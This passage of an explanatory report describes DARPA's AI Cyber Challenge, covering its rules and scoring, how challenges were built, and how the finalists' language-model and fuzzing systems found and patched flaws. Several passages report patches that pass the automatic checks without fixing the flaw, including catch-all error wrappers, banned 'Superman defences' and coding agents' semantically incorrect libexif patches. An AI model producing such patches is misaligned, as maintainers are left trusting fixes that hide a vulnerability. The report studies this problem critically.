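# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and AI developers' role in finding and fixing software flaws

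## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and who took part?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition run from August 2023 to August 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams of academics, hackers and security companies built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human intervention. The systems were built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. DARPA's health counterpart, ARPA-H, joined in March 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied technology and advice. Prizes totalled $29.5 million, and the largest went to Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from universities and Samsung.

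### A flaw and its repair

A small program written in the language C to print hospital wristbands might read a patient's name from a file and copy it into a buffer, a stretch of memory for which the programmer reserved 32 bytes. Most names fit, but if the programmer forgot to check the length, a 60-letter name would run past the end of the buffer and overwrite whatever is next to it in memory.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. A file with a 60-letter name that crashes the program is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that proves the flaw exists by triggering it. A crash by itself gains an attacker little. But if the neighbouring memory holds the address of the instruction that the program will run next, an attacker who chooses the surplus letters carefully can put a different address there and take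 over the machine. A file that does this is an exploit. The patch, or repair, might be a single line that checks the length of the name before copying it. It is also easy to write a bad patch, such as one that stops the crashes by rejecting every file, which would leave the program unable to produce any wristbands.

Programmers often find such flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. The wristband program's login screen and printer connection would get in the way, so somebody first writes a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs straight to the name-reading code. C doesn't automatically check for writes outside the memory set aside for data, so a 33-letter name may corrupt one unimportant byte without making the program fail. Programmers therefore add a sanitizer, extra code that checks for such errors and halts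 the program at the first byte written out of bounds.

At the competition's kickoff, the organisers gave contestants an example of a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The code reserved memory according to one length in an incoming message and copied data according to another, without comparing the two. Team Atlanta wrote after the semifinal that an expert can spot this mistake by reading the code, but that building a message that triggers it is far harder. The team had prepared for a contest in spotting suspicious code, where it expected language models to do well. It turned to fuzzing after learning that a proof of vulnerability (PoV) meant an input the referee could run.

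Java prevents writes past the end of a buffer, so a Java sanitizer has to look for other misbehaviour, such as an input that makes the program execute a system command. But Jenkins, a Java tool in the contest, runs commands for developers as part of its normal work. Team Atlanta noted that whether a command counts as an attack depends on what the program is for.

### Why open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and modify. DARPA's launch announcement (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that such code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids, and said that volunteers often develop it. Omkhar Arasaratnam of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, said in The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* that open source underpins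 more than 90% of commercial software. The two figures measure different things and come from organisations that promote open source, but the argument does not depend on the exact share.

A flaw in shared code is a flaw in every product that includes it. Heartbleed, a bug in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years until 2014. By then, according to DARPA (2016), it had left an estimated half million secure servers open to theft. Defense One (2024) pointed out in its coverage of the contest that anyone can search public code for flaws to exploit or to fix.

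Using open-source code also helped the organisers, because they could copy real projects and add new flaws to the copies. No person or language model had seen these synthetic vulnerabilities before, and the code around them was realistically large and messy.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had already run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. According to *CGC*, DARPA's page on the programme, it began with over 100 teams and ended on 4 August 2016 with a seven-team final in Las Vegas. Each finalist entered a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The systems ran on an isolated network, where their makers could not access them.

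Brumley (2018), whose team won, described the contest in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. DARPA's referee sent programs to the competing systems, which looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and sent back patched versions. A system earned points when its exploit worked against rivals' copies of a program. The referee tested each patch for remaining vulnerabilities, lost functions and slowdown, then gave it to the rivals, who could copy it or look for a way around it. The contest ran for more than 95 rounds. Slow patches lost points, so if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Brumley's system might score better by leaving the flawed original in place.

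A high score in the 2016 contest did not always mean good security. Team Atlanta, some of whose members competed that year, recalled that systems that reacted to events and kept their programs available tended to outscore those that concentrated on fixing bugs.

Brumley's system, Mayhem, won $2 million and a place in the human hacking tournament at DEF CON, the hacker conference held in Las Vegas every August. It finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, said in *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (DARPA, 2016) that DARPA's contest had given "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed. However, the contest used only custom programs in a test environment that DARPA had built for the event.

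*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the leader of Team Atlanta, compares AIxCC with the 2016 contest. In 2016, the systems worked on binaries, compiled programs without their source code, on a special operating system called DECREE. The AIxCC systems received the source code of real C and Java projects and could use language models, which offered techniques that contestants in 2016 did not have.

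The tasks also differed from those of the 2016 contest. A proof of vulnerability in that contest was typically a simple exploit, while in AIxCC causing a crash was enough. In 2016 a system could insert a guard value into every function to catch overflows without knowing where the bug was. Such blanket defences lost their value in AIxCC, where a patch had to stop the flaw and leave the program working as its owners intended.

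### The launch and the four companies

The White House announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference held just before DEF CON. Its statement, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), described a contest to protect the country's most important software and demonstrate what AI could do for security. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that attackers were already using AI to find vulnerabilities faster and that the government wanted defenders to move faster still. VOA carried the report as *US Launches Contest to Use AI to Prevent Government System Hacks*. In FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge*, Neuberger looked forward to applying the winners' work across the federal government and mentioned bugs in energy grids and transport signalling.

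DARPA's staff were more tentative. Perri Adams, the first programme manager, began her account of the benefits with "if successful". Her successor, Andrew Carney, said in DARPA (2024) that the agency was exploring whether AI could find and fix vulnerabilities more effectively, whereas the White House had said the contest would demonstrate this.

At launch, the government asked Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to lend their expertise and make their models available to competitors. (A month earlier, seven AI companies had given the White House voluntary commitments on managing the technology's risks.) The government did not ask the four companies, in either launch statement, to search for vulnerabilities themselves or to measure how well their models could do it. That December, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) added that they would provide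 credits for models and computing and help design the challenges. They could not compete, because DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) excluded the contest's official collaborators and any of their employees acting in the course of their jobs. OpenSSF served as an adviser, responsible for keeping the challenges realistic and helping to get the finished tools into use.

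### Timetable and money

DARPA originally planned a qualifying event in spring 2024, with up to 20 semifinalists and up to five finalists. In December 2023 it raised the number of finalists to seven and merged the qualifier into the semifinal, which gave every team until July 2024 to build its system.

Teams could enter through two tracks. The Small Business Track offered $1 million each to as many as seven American firms, which government experts chose based on written proposals. In March 2024 DARPA (2024) named the winners: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Zellic, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug, VERSATIL and PANACEA. All other teams entered through the Open Track, which provided no money in advance. Competitors could be of any nationality, as long as each team had at least one US citizen or permanent resident.

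Press reports gave several totals for the prizes, mostly because some left out the small-business awards. The sum in the final rules is simple enough:

| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Track, March 2024 | 7 × $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 7 × $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| All stages | | $29.5 million |

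ARPA-H joined on 21 March 2024, about a week after federal officials opened an investigation into the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. The agency committed $20 million to improve protection for hospitals, pharmacies and medical devices (DARPA, 2024). DARPA described this as an expansion of the prize pool, but the rules it issued eight days later still listed the total as $29.5 million. It is therefore unclear how much of ARPA-H's money went into prizes and how much into getting the technology adopted afterwards.

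The semifinal took place at DEF CON in August 2024. Every system faced the same five modified projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3 and the file parser Apache Tika. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, while DARPA (2024) reported nearly 40 systems and The Record reported 39 teams, down from more than 90. The counts may differ because some are of teams and others of working submissions. All three sources give seven finalists. To qualify, a team also had to outperform a baseline of the best publicly available tools.

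### The finalists

The seven teams had a year to improve their systems. In 2025 they had three unscored practice rounds, then one scored round of about 143 hours. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025 (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The table lists the teams in order of final score, with their backgrounds as DARPA (2025) described them.

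| Team | System | Who they were | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | New York security firm, with a core team of ten engineers | $3 million |
| Theori | RoboDuck | AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea | $1.5 million |
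| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Academics and students led from Texas A&M University | none |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | More than 30 academic hackers, from a group founded at UC Santa Barbara | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Students and professors from five universities, led by Northwestern | none |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Researchers at Smart Information Flow Technologies, a small research firm | none |

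Four of the seven small businesses that received early funding reached the final. Team Atlanta and Theori, which finished first and third, reached the final without that funding. Georgia Tech and Samsung, both part of Team Atlanta, had not been eligible to apply for it.

Several contestants had competed in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, so much of the field knew the older methods well. Shellphish had taken third place, and in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast on the AI Cyber Challenge's results, Tyler Nighswander of Theori recalled being on the team that won in 2016. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office behind the AI Cyber Challenge, said in the same podcast that many competitors were initially sceptical of language models and expected traditional program analysis to win.

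Every finalist had to publish its system as open-source software to collect its prizes. The rule exempted commercial products that a system relied on, so the companies' language models stayed closed. Four teams released their code on the day of the announcement, and all seven had done so by late September 2025. DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, to finalists that got their tools working on real infrastructure software. They paid it out in steps of $10,000.

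## How did the rules define good defensive work?

The organisers designed the final's scoring around the open-source maintainers and contributors who would have to deal with the results. A system earned the most points for repairing a flaw, fewer for proving that one existed, and the fewest for judging somebody else's report. It lost points for slowness and for work that would waste a maintainer's time. The formulas are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

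### One challenge from start to finish

One of the smaller challenges used libexif, an open-source library of about 16,000 lines that reads the information cameras store inside photos, such as the date and exposure. The organisers prepared a change that edited 210 lines in 12 files. Zhang and colleagues, who catalogued the challenges, list its flaw as a buffer overflow, the same kind of flaw as in the wristband program.

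The contest imitated ordinary software development. The challenges sat on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, and new code there triggered an automatic message to the competing systems. Each system received the old version of libexif, the change, a six-hour deadline, and tools for building and running the software. Its makers could not intervene, because the organisers had cut off their access when the round opened. The system could reach the contest's servers, the approved language models and whatever it needed to build the code, but not the rest of the internet. It could face up to eight challenges at a time, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

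The libexif challenge was a delta scan, in which a system had to find flaws that one set of changes had introduced or exposed. A flaw in old code counted if, for example, a new setting switched on a broken feature that no input could reach before. A crash that also happened in the old version did not count. The other type of challenge was a full scan, which represented the release of a new version and gave the system 12 hours to search the whole codebase.

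A system could submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which consisted of input data and the name of the harness that should run it. For libexif, the input would imitate the data in a photo. The organisers ran the input and rejected it if it did not crash the program reliably. They gave no points for a crash caused by a fault in the harness.

The system could also send a patch, a list of lines to add to and remove from the C or Java source code. The organisers applied the patch, rebuilt the software and ran its functional tests, which check that a program still does its job. The system might not be able to run these tests itself. After the deadline, the organisers tried the patch against every crashing input they had for that flaw, including those from rival teams.

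In DARPA's illustration, three teams and the organisers supply five inputs that trigger one flaw, and a patch has to stop all five. A patch to the wristband program that rejected only names of exactly 60 letters would fail as soon as a rival submitted a name of 61. Trail of Bits, a finalist, expected this rule to encourage teams to fix the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one bad input (*Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*, 2025). One team's PoV could also defeat another team's patch and lower its accuracy, as Trail of Bits noted in *AIxCC finals* (2025).

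During the libexif challenge, the organisers also sent out a false report of a flaw in the code. Such reports imitated the alerts that developers get from static analysers, tools that look for suspicious code without running it. The alerts use a standard format called SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format). A system had to decide whether the report was correct and justify its decision in writing. Over the whole final, the organisers sent 13 of these reports, eight true and five false, and none came with an input that crashed the program.

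Finally, a system could submit a bundle, which linked its findings about a single flaw. A bundle might pair a patch with the input it was meant to stop, or either of them with a SARIF report. Without bundles, a maintainer who receives dozens of crashing inputs and several patches would have to work out which belong together.

### The points

| Submission | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
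| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | A crash that the organisers could reproduce |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Stopping every known crash from a flaw and passing the functional tests |
| SARIF assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on a report |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Correct links between findings; wrong links lost points |

Zhang and colleagues say the weights reflect how useful each task is to developers. A patch fixes the problem, while a PoV only demonstrates it. Judging reports received the lowest weight because the organisers considered it partly subjective.

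The ranges for the first three come from a time penalty. Each submission's full value was multiplied by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × time allowed)

so an immediate patch earned 6 points, one sent halfway through earned 4.5, and one sent at the deadline earned 3. For a SARIF report, the clock started when the report went out.

A bundle that paired a PoV with a patch was worth half their combined points, up to 4. Linking both to a true SARIF report added 3. If any link was wrong, the bundle's value was subtracted from the team's score. Zhang and colleagues give the worst case as −7, but under DARPA's formula the SARIF link added nothing to a wrong bundle's value, which would limit the loss to 4.

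The organisers added up the points for a challenge and then multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. Inaccurate submissions included inputs that did not reproduce a crash, patches that fixed nothing, surplus patches for the same flaw, wrong verdicts on reports and wrong bundles. Some submissions counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate. These included patches that built correctly but failed the functional tests, since developers routinely revise patches after seeing test results, and second working inputs for the same flaw, since extra inputs help to test patches.

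Suppose a system submits a PoV for libexif almost immediately and a patch three hours into the six allowed. The PoV earns 2 points and the patch 4.5, for a total of 6.5. If the system also submits two useless patches, only half of its four submissions are accurate, so its score is multiplied by 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 and falls to about 6.1. A third useless patch lowers accuracy to 40% and the score to about 5.7. Zhang and colleagues report these reductions as 6% and 13%.

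If the system correctly bundles the PoV with the patch, it gains another 3.25 points before the accuracy adjustment. If the challenge has two flaws and the system links the PoV for one to the patch for the other, it loses 3.25 points instead. A patch alone could earn at most 6 points, but adding its PoV and a correct bundle raised the maximum to 12.

Only repeated errors seem to have lowered a team's score significantly, although Kim and colleagues wrote that any false submissions would. In the libexif example, a single useless patch would lower the score by 0.08 points, whereas each hour's delay in sending the good patch lowered it by half a point. A system that spent an hour double-checking its patch would therefore lose more than one that sent two bad patches along with a good one. The penalty grew quickly after that, and a system with nine errors for every accurate submission kept only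 about a third of its points.

The multiplier also applied to each challenge separately, so mistakes on a challenge where a system had scored no points carried no penalty. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers wanted to leave room for experiments while discouraging spam. Under a separate rule, DARPA could disqualify a team that exploited the scoring without fixing flaws.

### How the organisers made the challenges

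The scored part of the final had 48 challenges (32 delta scans and 16 full scans), built from the code of 24 projects. They contained 63 vulnerabilities known to the organisers, 40 in C and 23 in Java. These figures are from Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database. Kim and colleagues, writing soon after the contest, counted 50 scored challenges and 70 vulnerabilities.

The projects ranged from libexif to Wireshark, a network traffic inspection tool with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers began with a list of software that matters to critical infrastructure and healthcare. They then worked with the team behind OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, to add software that the service did not yet cover. OSS-Fuzz has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, according to Kim and colleagues. The organisers reused its harnesses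 and build instructions, which spared them much of the engineering that each project had required in the semifinal.

The harnesses also limited the search. For scoring, a vulnerability was a flaw that could cause a crash when an input reached it through a harness. The video decoder dav1d had one harness, while nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, had 55.

Most of the 63 flaws were synthetic, so that models could not rely on memory. People wrote these by hand, inspired by old bugs. A few were real flaws that had turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges, or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had reported. DARPA also forbade systems to compare the challenge code with the public version or to look for signs of the organisers' programming style. Either method could have located the planted code without analysing its security.

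Synthetic flaws avoid the problem of memorisation, but their creators decide how difficult and realistic they are. At least three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking games, and the correct repair was to delete them. Another five were the same mistake at different places in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a proxy program. The organisers' notes indicate that they deliberately made many of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and the Linux component systemd easy to find, to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The total of 63 therefore includes quite different kinds of task.

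Zero-days, real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers did not know about, earned the same points as planted flaws. Several challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days. They included all three projects that Zhang and colleagues class as healthcare software.

### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system had to prove that a flaw existed before it could score points for patching it. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required the system to submit an input that triggered the flaw and to name both the change that had introduced it and the sanitizer that would detect it. If all three were correct, the referee issued an identification number, without which a patch could not score. Zhang and colleagues note that this rule held back systems that wrote good patches but struggled to find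 flaws.

The final dropped the requirement, so a system could repair a flaw that it had spotted in the code but could not trigger. This suited mistakes like the Linux kernel example. However, a patch scored only if it stopped a crash that a rival team or the organisers had produced. A correct patch for a real flaw that nobody had triggered earned nothing and counted as inaccurate.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
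|---|---|---|
| Which flaws a system could patch for points | Those it had proved itself | Those that any team or the organisers had proved |
| A second PoV for the same flaw | Lowered accuracy | No effect |
| Speed | Last tie-breaker | Worth up to half the points |
| Variety of flaws | Could double the score | No separate bonus |
| Custom language models | Banned | Allowed, if the team published them |
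| Computing for each system | Three machines with 64 virtual processors each | $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use |

The semifinal had also favoured repair, but its scoring formula was more complicated. It took the logarithm of total discoveries, so each new discovery added less than the one before, while every patch kept its full value. The final's fixed values, 2 for a discovery and 6 for a patch, were easier to follow and made a system's tenth discovery worth as much as its first.

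DARPA banned custom models in 2024 because it wanted to see what the companies' general-purpose models could do. In the final, teams could train their own models if the organisers could reproduce them. Spending limits remained strict, and submissions that arrived after a team had used up either budget did not count.

The practice rounds introduced these conditions gradually. According to Kim and colleagues, the first round had two challenges, with 48 hours for each. The third had 30 challenges, three of them without harnesses, and used the final's time limits of 6 and 12 hours.

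### What the scores left out

A flaw earned points only if it could cause a crash or trigger a sanitizer, so a missing permission check that lets one patient read another's records could easily earn nothing. Systems did not have to write a working exploit, and points did not depend on how much damage an attacker could do.

Building harnesses earned no points either. The organisers included five challenges without harnesses, one of them based on OpenSSL, the library in which Heartbleed had gone unnoticed. Systems could attempt these as unscored research but got no extra budget for them. The scored challenges therefore tested systems only on projects where people had already written harnesses.

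The largest gap in the rules was in judging whether a patch fixed a flaw or only hid it. DARPA banned what it called Superman defences, unrealistic patches that hide a problem. For example, if a program crashes because it releases the same piece of memory twice, deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory as it ran. DARPA also promised reviews after the round, and Kim and colleagues say that these included manual assessment. Even so, the scoring formula gave a patch either its full value or nothing, and the main evidence was whether the patch passed the functional tests and stopped the known crashes.

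A patch could pass those automatic checks and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues later tried coding agents on the contest's flaws, they found libexif patches that changed the code calling a faulty memory function but not the function itself. These patches passed the checks, and experts noticed the problem only when they read them. A patch is semantically incorrect if it passes the tests but leaves the cause of the flaw in place or breaks something the program should do.

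Slow patches lost points in 2016. For the final, DARPA considered awards for patches that kept software fast and for systems that used their resources efficiently, but these awards would not affect the ranking. Explanations did not affect the score either. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of research on automated detection, listed the quality of explanations as something the competition did not explicitly evaluate. In the final, a system had to justify its verdict on a SARIF report in writing, but the only stated requirement was that the text not be empty.

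## How did the finalists' systems find and fix flaws?

All seven finalists combined language models with fuzzers, but in very different proportions. BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, searched for flaws by fuzzing and used models mainly to supply starting inputs. Theori's RoboDuck could go from reading code to a working proof of vulnerability (PoV) without a fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the code of all seven systems, describe two routes to a PoV, one starting with a fuzzer and the other with suspect code. Five teams built both.

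### Fuzzing with a model's help

A modern fuzzer begins with a few sample inputs, called seeds. It makes small random changes to them and records which parts of the program each new input reaches. If an input reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer adds it to a collection called the corpus and goes on changing it. The finalists started from the fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz uses, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java.

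Random changes work badly on programs that check their input strictly. If the wristband program's files were compressed, almost any random change would corrupt the compressed data, and the program would reject the file before reaching the code that copies the name. A fuzzer could run for hours without testing that code.

Five teams therefore had a language model read the harness, work out what input it expects and produce examples. The model usually wrote a Python program to generate the inputs, because such a program can use existing libraries, for instance to build a valid ZIP file. The system ran the program and added the results to the corpus for the fuzzer to change at random.

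Four teams, including Theori, used a model when the fuzzer stopped reaching new code. Their systems looked for code that no input had reached and asked the model for an input that would reach it. According to Theori (2025), this commonly worked even when the fuzzer had started from a large collection of inputs. Shellphish's version, Grammar Guy, had a model write a grammar, a set of rules for valid inputs, and revise it after seeing which code the resulting inputs had missed.

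### Starting from suspect code

The other route is closer to how a human researcher works. The system first lists places in the code that might contain a flaw. Static analysers find some of these, and models that read the code find others. The rest come from searches for functions that are dangerous if an attacker controls their inputs, such as a Java function that runs system commands. Most are false alarms, so the system filters the list before examining any of them closely.

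An agent then tries to write an input that triggers each remaining candidate. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, reads the result and chooses the next step. Three teams split this task between two agents. One looked for an input that reached the suspect code, and the other altered that input until the code misbehaved. For the wristband program, the first agent would write a file that the program accepts, and the second would lengthen the name.

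Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes RoboDuck's work on a flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely. The flaw, which FreeRDP's maintainers have since fixed, was an integer overflow, a calculation whose result does not fit in the space reserved for it. Theori had fuzzed the program for many hours on many processor cores without triggering the flaw.

The static analyser Infer flagged the line, but reported little more than the location and type of the problem. RoboDuck's agent used a helper agent to explain the code and find a harness that could reach it. The agent's early inputs failed, and a debugging agent found that the program rejected them because they lacked an identifier the protocol requires. The agent added the identifier and produced a working PoV after about 40 minutes and $4.25 of model use. This was one of the better runs. Theori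 says its system spotted the flaw several times in testing but rarely triggered it.

### How the two routes helped each other

An agent's failed input can still be useful because it may reach the right function with a slightly wrong value, and a fuzzer can quickly try thousands of similar values. All five teams whose agents wrote PoVs passed the agents' inputs to their fuzzers, and Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer use them to crash the program before the agent did. In Fuzzing Brain's system, the models and the fuzzer shared a folder of inputs. The models filled it so fast that the system had to delete anything older than ten minutes (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*).

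Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also gave their agents data on which code the fuzzers had reached. If a fuzzer had reached a suspect function without causing a crash, an agent could start from the fuzzer's input and work only on causing the crash.

### From a crash to a patch

All seven systems wrote patches in roughly the same way:

1. Find the cause of the crash from the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code.
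2. Ask a model to write a fix.
3. Apply the fix and rebuild the program.
4. Run the PoV again to see whether the program still crashes.
5. Run the project's own tests to see whether the program still works.
6. If any step fails, show the model what went wrong and try again.

A program often crashes some distance from the mistake, so four teams built a separate component to look for the cause. Three of them compared several PoVs for the same flaw, which can show what the crashes have in common. 42-b3yond-6ug skipped the project's tests.

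Rerunning the PoV is a weak check on its own. Team Atlanta pointed out that a patch could wrap a Java program in code that catches every error, which would stop the crash without fixing the flaw. Its system therefore used a model to judge whether each patch fixed the cause. Shellphish fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to see whether it would still crash. Such checks are slow on large projects, and Team Atlanta needed more than ten minutes to test one patch for the web server Nginx.

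### A real flaw in SQLite

In the semifinal, Team Atlanta's Atlantis found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite that the organisers had not planted. The team earned no points for it, because the semifinal counted only planted flaws. SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw in August 2024. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* says that no other team found a real flaw in that round.

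The flaw was in SQLite's text search, which can split text into groups of three characters so that users can search for parts of words. A command that sets up such a search can include options, each with a name and a value, such as "case_sensitive 1". SQLite's code read the list of options two items at a time and assumed every name had a value. If a command ended with "case_sensitive" and no value, the code read one place past the end of the list. A harness that passes commands to SQLite could trigger the flaw with one line of text.

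The real mistake was failing to check that names and values came in pairs, though the crash looked like the result of an empty address. SQLite had reserved slightly more memory than the list needed, so the stray read stayed inside the reserved block, where a sanitizer couldn't detect it. SQLite had also filled the block with zeros, so the code took a zero as the address of the missing value and crashed when it tried to read from that address.

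Team Atlanta later gave two models the crash log, the PoVs and the faulty function, and asked each for a patch in a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a check for an empty address, which stopped the crash but left the stray read in place. GPT-4o added a check on the length of the list. Team Atlanta wrote that this protected only one of the two options, but in the code it published the check comes before both. The patched program still reads past the end of the list before it makes the check.

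Atlantis's patch checked that a value existed before reading it, and returned an error if it didn't. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build SQLite and to write, revise and test the patch. SQLite's maintainers also needed more than one attempt at their own fix. They first changed three similar functions, two of which already had the necessary check, and later replaced those changes with a single test that the number of items is even. Google's Big Sleep system found another flaw in SQLite later that year.

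### Duplicates and timing

A fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashing inputs for one flaw, and a system that wrote a patch for each would waste its budget. To identify duplicates, most systems compared stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed. Two crashes with matching traces probably have the same cause. When Fuzzing Brain's system found crashes in different places, it showed the reports to three models and treated the crashes as duplicates if at least two models agreed. Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, also treated two crashes as the same flaw if one patch stopped both.

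Grouping crashes too broadly can hide real flaws. The proxy program shadowsocks-libev had the same mistake on five different lines, and some systems merged the five into one.

Every team submitted PoVs immediately, because duplicates carried no penalty. Surplus patches lowered accuracy, so four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they knew of. Atlantis and Buttercup sent these patches at once. Shellphish's system waited at least an hour in case new crashes changed the set, and BugBuster recalculated every hour.

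Three teams also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they could not trigger. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes before submitting one, and only if its other patches were succeeding. Fuzzing Brain's system waited until half the time had passed and submitted at most three per challenge, while Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Atlantis could also write such patches, but Team Atlanta switched the feature off after testing it, to protect its accuracy.

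### Atlantis: many methods at once

Team Atlanta expected individual methods to fail, so it ran several side by side. Its system, Atlantis, had three bug finders, one for C, one for Java and one, called Multilang, for both. Different groups within the team built them and deliberately made opposite choices. The C bug finder changed how each program was compiled, which gave it more information but could break the build, and it used models sparingly. Multilang avoided such changes and relied much more on models. The three shared few parts, so a fault in one was unlikely to stop the others.

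Kim and colleagues explain that different fuzzers do well on different programs. The C system therefore ran three fuzzers, libFuzzer, AFL++ and LibAFL, and shared useful inputs among them. It also had a directed fuzzer, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen piece of code. The Java system concentrated on functions that an attacker could use to do harm.

For each challenge, a manager program built the software and divided the computing and model budgets among the parts of Atlantis. It reran every PoV in a copy of the organisers' environment. In delta scans, where only newly introduced flaws counted, it also checked that the PoV did not crash the old version. If a PoV passed and was not a duplicate, the manager submitted it and requested a patch.

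Multilang was the most productive part. According to the logs, which Kim and colleagues warn are incomplete, it supplied 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed checks.

Atlantis had eight patching agents, six built by the team and two open-source coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. Some followed fixed steps, while others chose which code to read. Models can give a different answer each time, and to take advantage of this, Team Atlanta collected varied attempts and used the PoV to reject the bad ones. Atlantis stopped when one patch passed all its checks. Team Atlanta was also the only finalist to use a custom model in the final, a version of Meta's open model Llama that it trained to choose which code to read before patching.

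This variety did not protect Atlantis from simple mistakes in the code that all its parts depended on. To avoid patching harnesses by accident, Atlantis ignored files with "fuzz" in their path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had added the prefix "ossfuzz" to the names of the test projects, which would have made Atlantis ignore every file in them. The team fixed the code in time, and later found that the projects in the final did not use the prefix.

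### Buttercup: fixed steps and cheaper models

Trail of Bits split the work into small tasks and used models only for those that conventional tools did badly. Its *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) sums up the approach as not expecting models to do what they aren't good at.

Buttercup's search relied on the standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers. Many small programs each picked a harness, fuzzed it briefly and added any useful inputs to a shared corpus. Models wrote the first seeds for each harness and inputs to reach code that the fuzzers had missed. They also looked for flaws directly, which was the most expensive task because they had to explore the code and test their guesses.

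Buttercup used conventional analysis tools to build a searchable index of each program's functions and data types, so its models could look up a function by name without reading whole files.

Buttercup's patcher divided its work among agents that found the cause, planned a fix, wrote it and reviewed failures. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) counts seven agents, while Zhang and colleagues count four. Ordinary code usually determined which agent ran next, and a model chose only after an error. The model returned rewritten code, which other software turned into a patch. This avoided the mistakes that Theori found models often made with line numbers and other details of the patch format.

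Buttercup's patcher was under 6,000 lines of Python. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that one Buttercup patch changed a single line and another was over 300 lines long, the longest in the contest.

Buttercup used mid-tier models because the team believed they were good enough for small, well-defined tasks. Its preferred model for patching was GPT-4.1, but about $20,600 of the $21,100 the team spent on models in the final went to Anthropic, which suggests that most of the cost came from searching for flaws with Claude.

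Even this simpler design could fail completely. In the second practice round, an overlong filename stopped Buttercup after three challenges. When the team later reran the round with the problem fixed, the system succeeded on every challenge.

### RoboDuck: agents and bug candidates

Some of Theori's members had helped win the 2016 contest with conventional methods, but the team chose to rely on models for nearly everything. It expected RoboDuck to improve automatically as models did. The team organised the system around bug candidates, which are reports of possible flaws, and kept fuzzing mainly as a backup.

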